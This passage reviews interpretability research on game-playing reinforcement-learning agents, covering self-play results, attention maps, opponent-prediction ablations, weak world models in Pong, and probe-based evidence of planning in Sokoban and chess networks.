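Tampuu and colleagues also matched a self-play agent against one that had trained for just as long against the scripted paddle, and the self-play agent won by an average of 21 to 2. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result. An agent trained against one fixed opponent beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 but lost 0.7 to 14.3 to an agent trained by self-play. The losing agent had learned from rallies generated by a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in the game. The researchers had expected this to prepare it for unfamiliar opponents, but it did not.

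Self-play agents are therefore better subjects than scripted-opponent agents for the masks in the table. A non-exhaustive search in October 2026 found no study that hid the agent's own side and the opponent's side in turn from a self-play agent in a video game. The experiments with simulated robots hid only the opponent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) also applies masks during self-play, but its masks remove some of one player's possible actions, not part of its observation.

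### Attention along future paths

Some agents have a design that reveals more than a saliency map can. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an agent that receives the picture only through four attention maps. For each map, the agent's memory produces a query q, a list of numbers that specifies what to look for. Every location (i, j) has a key Kᵢⱼ, which the network compares with the query, and a list of contents Vᵢⱼ. The location's weight is

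Aᵢⱼ = exp(q · Kᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(q · Kᵢ′ⱼ′)

and the part of the network that chooses actions receives only the weighted sum Σ AᵢⱼVᵢⱼ. A location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The map is therefore part of the calculation that leads to the action, whereas a researcher computes a saliency map afterwards.

In the maze games Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the agent's attention moved along the corridors ahead of the player. When a ghost was on one path, the agent took another. In Breakout, the attention narrowed to a point on the ball's path before the ball got there, and the paddle moved once the ball crossed that point. Mott and colleagues call these points trip wires. Blur maps would miss attention to such empty background.

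We would expect an agent that plans to attend to its future path, but an agent that simply turns back whenever it detects a ghost in the corridor ahead would also have to check the corridor. A trip wire looks even more like a reflex, since the agent watches one place and moves when something arrives. Mott and colleagues caution that the attention maps may not fully explain a decision.

They also tested whether attention affected behaviour by pasting an image of a fish into the submarine game Seaquest, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent moved towards the fish, fired and turned away. The shot could not destroy an image, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responded to what it attended to, but it doesn't show that the agent had predicted the result of its shot.

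### Removing a prediction of the opponent's goal

A more direct experiment is to give an agent a prediction about its opponent and later take the prediction away. Petran and Edelkamp (2027) did this in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, a conference paper released in October 2026. In their game, two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each player sees only the squares near it.

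A separate network takes up to 50 of the agent's past observations and produces a heatmap of the probability that each square is the opponent's next destination. To train this network, Petran and Edelkamp labelled each moment of finished games with the place where the opponent next found food. The agent receives the heatmap as an extra layer of its observation. A baseline agent has the same design but no heatmap.

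After training, they set every value in the heatmap to zero and let the agent play on. This splits its advantage over the baseline into two parts:

J(map) − J(baseline) = [J(map) − J(blank)] + [J(blank) − J(baseline)]

J(map) is the trained agent's average return with the heatmap intact, and J(blank) is the same agent's average return with the heatmap zeroed. The first bracket is the return the agent loses when the prediction is removed during play. The second is the rest of its advantage, which may include any lasting benefit from training with the heatmap.

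The table gives results, in units of food, against the opponent used in training. The agent sees either 2 or 5 squares in each direction. Its learning target includes either one or three actual rewards, followed by the agent's own estimate of later rewards. The baseline often trained badly when the target included only one actual reward.

| Food, view and rewards in target | Advantage over baseline | Lost when heatmap is blank | Remaining advantage |
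|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 2 squares, three rewards | 0.64 | 1.10 | −0.47 |
| Sparse, 5 squares, three rewards | 0.41 | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| Sparse, 5 squares, one reward | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Dense, 2 squares, one reward | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

In the first row, the agent relied so heavily on the predicted heatmap during play that, without it, it did worse than an agent that had never had one. In the last row, blanking the heatmap made almost no difference, so nearly all of the advantage came from better training. Comparing only the scores of the two complete agents would have shown similar advantages in both rows and missed this difference.

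The loss in the first row may be partly due to unfamiliar input, as Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge. The probabilities in a heatmap always add up to 1, so the agent had never received a map of zeros. A map with 1/121 in every square would be a better test, because it would remove the prediction but still be a valid set of probabilities. The heatmap also summarises past observations that the baseline does not receive, so some of its benefit could come from memory. Each condition had only three training runs, although the dense-food result combines six.

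Petran and Edelkamp also tested an opponent that goes for the food nearest to the agent. When training went well, the heatmap gave an average advantage of only 0.12 or 0.02 against this opponent, depending on the view. They explain that the opponent's goal depends on the agent's position, which the agent already knows. The same argument applies to Pong's scripted paddle, which follows the ball.

This experiment shows that an agent can use a prediction of what its opponent will do, but not that the agent compares the consequences of its own possible moves. An agent following a simple rule, such as avoiding food the opponent is about to reach, would also benefit from the heatmap.

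### Strong Pong agents with weak world models

An agent that plans needs some way to predict the results of its actions. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) found that a world-model agent, which learns partly from games that a network generates, can play well even if its world model is a poor substitute for the game.

Five existing kinds of world-model agent were trained on Pong, and their world models were then frozen. A new policy was trained from scratch inside each frozen model and tested in the real game. If the model had been a reliable copy of Pong, the new policy should have played about as well as the original agent.

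| Agent | Original policy's return | Return of policy trained in frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When Lu and colleagues let a separately trained Pong agent play inside the models, the ball sometimes disappeared, changed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off a paddle. In one example, the agent's own paddle vanished. The original policies did not expose these faults, because they had developed together with the models and produced rallies that looked normal.

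Lu and colleagues suggest that each model only has to be accurate near the agent's current style of play, and that new data from the real game keeps correcting the model during training. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. Of the five agents, two clearly got worse, one was affected less, one did not get worse, and one gave an irregular result. Constant correction explains some of the gap but not all of it.

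A high return in Pong is therefore poor evidence that an agent has an accurate general model of the game. The agent may still predict accurately in the few kinds of rally it normally plays, and that may be enough against a scripted opponent. The results come from only one training run per agent. They also do not measure how well the models predict the opponent's paddle, which a test of anticipation would need to measure.

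### Changing a plan inside the network

Stronger evidence of planning comes from finding a plan inside a network, changing it and checking whether the agent follows the new one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They chose not to use saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective.

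Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has no separate world model, but its memory has the same 8-by-8 layout as the board. For each square, linear probes on this memory could predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, far better than probes that received only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent used the time to improve its plan.

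To test whether the agent followed these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed the activity g at certain squares to

g′ = g + w

where w is the direction in the network's activity that a probe associates with a particular plan. One change marked the short route as a route the agent would not take, and another marked the first step of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

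| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions were about the same size as the real ones, so they are a control, like an equal-area mask on the screen. The large difference between their effects shows that the agent responded to the particular plan, not merely to a disturbance in its memory. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of selected examples in which the agent seemed to drop a bad route for a better one. Sokoban also has no opponent, so the agent never has to predict anyone's reply.

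### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) covers a game that does have an opponent. It studies the network that suggests moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network was used without the program's usual search through future positions, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network.

They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position with a different best move. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activity for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, the original activity at that square had carried information the network needed.

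In one example, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate. Replacing the network's activity at the rook's destination square with activity from an altered position had an unusually large effect, although the rook move was still two turns away. Across all puzzles, making this replacement at the corresponding square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, the largest effect averaged 0.55. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

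The square of the opponent's reply did not have as large an effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may have been too obvious in these puzzles to need much calculation, or removing the opponent's best reply may not have made the first move look any worse. The network must consider the reply to some extent, since the rook's checkmate works only after the pawn has captured the knight. But the clearest evidence of look-ahead in this game concerns the player's own future move rather than the opponent's.

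*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line of play, though this varies greatly by position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that the network "forgets", and argues that learned habits can override its look-ahead. If so, finding look-ahead inside a network does not guarantee that the look-ahead determines the move.

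These results don't transfer directly to Pong. Leela's network learned from the output of an earlier version that searched through future positions, so its training favored learning to look ahead. A Pong agent trained against a scripted paddle gets no such examples and needs little look-ahead.

### Early attempts with two agents

Two informal projects have studied the internals of agents that play games with another player. Neither provides strong evidence, but they show problems that a proper test would have to avoid.

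The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* applies the methods of Bush and colleagues to a small cooperative game. Two agents must reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding, and neither knows the other's goal. At the start, a probe on the first agent's memory predicted the second agent's goal no better than chance, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.344. By the fifth step, the score had risen to 0.903.

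By then the second agent had been moving towards its goal, so the probe may have detected only its position. Training a probe on the visible positions alone would have tested this. When the author added the probe's direction for a different goal to the first agent's memory, that agent's behaviour hardly changed. The memory contained information about the other agent's goal, but the experiment did not show that the first agent used it. The two agents also shared network weights, which, as the author points out, makes it harder to tell whether one had inferred the other's goal from its movements.

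The other project involved two-player Pong. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *finding the estimate of the value of a state in rl agents*, tried to find an agent's value estimate without telling the probe what value to look for. They used the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. If f(s) is the probe's output from one player's point of view and f(s′) its output from the other's, the two should add up to zero. They trained the probe to minimise

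(f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

where α is a weight. The second part stops the probe from answering 0 to everything by pushing its outputs towards 1 or −1.

In several layers, the probe tracked which side the ball was on or approaching instead of the value. This could happen because a probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own side satisfies both parts of the formula perfectly without predicting who will win the point. Probes trained with the correct values did detect a value signal in the policy network, but Dumas and colleagues call the work an initial exploration and did not measure the accuracy of their probes.

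A better test in Pong could start with an agent trained by self-play against varied opponents. The researcher would train a probe to predict, while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, where the opponent's return will arrive. This probe would have to do better than one given only the visible positions and speeds. The researcher would then change the predicted arrival point inside the network without changing the screen. If the agent anticipates the return, its paddle should move towards the new point before the opponent hits the ball, and a random change of the same size should not have that effect.
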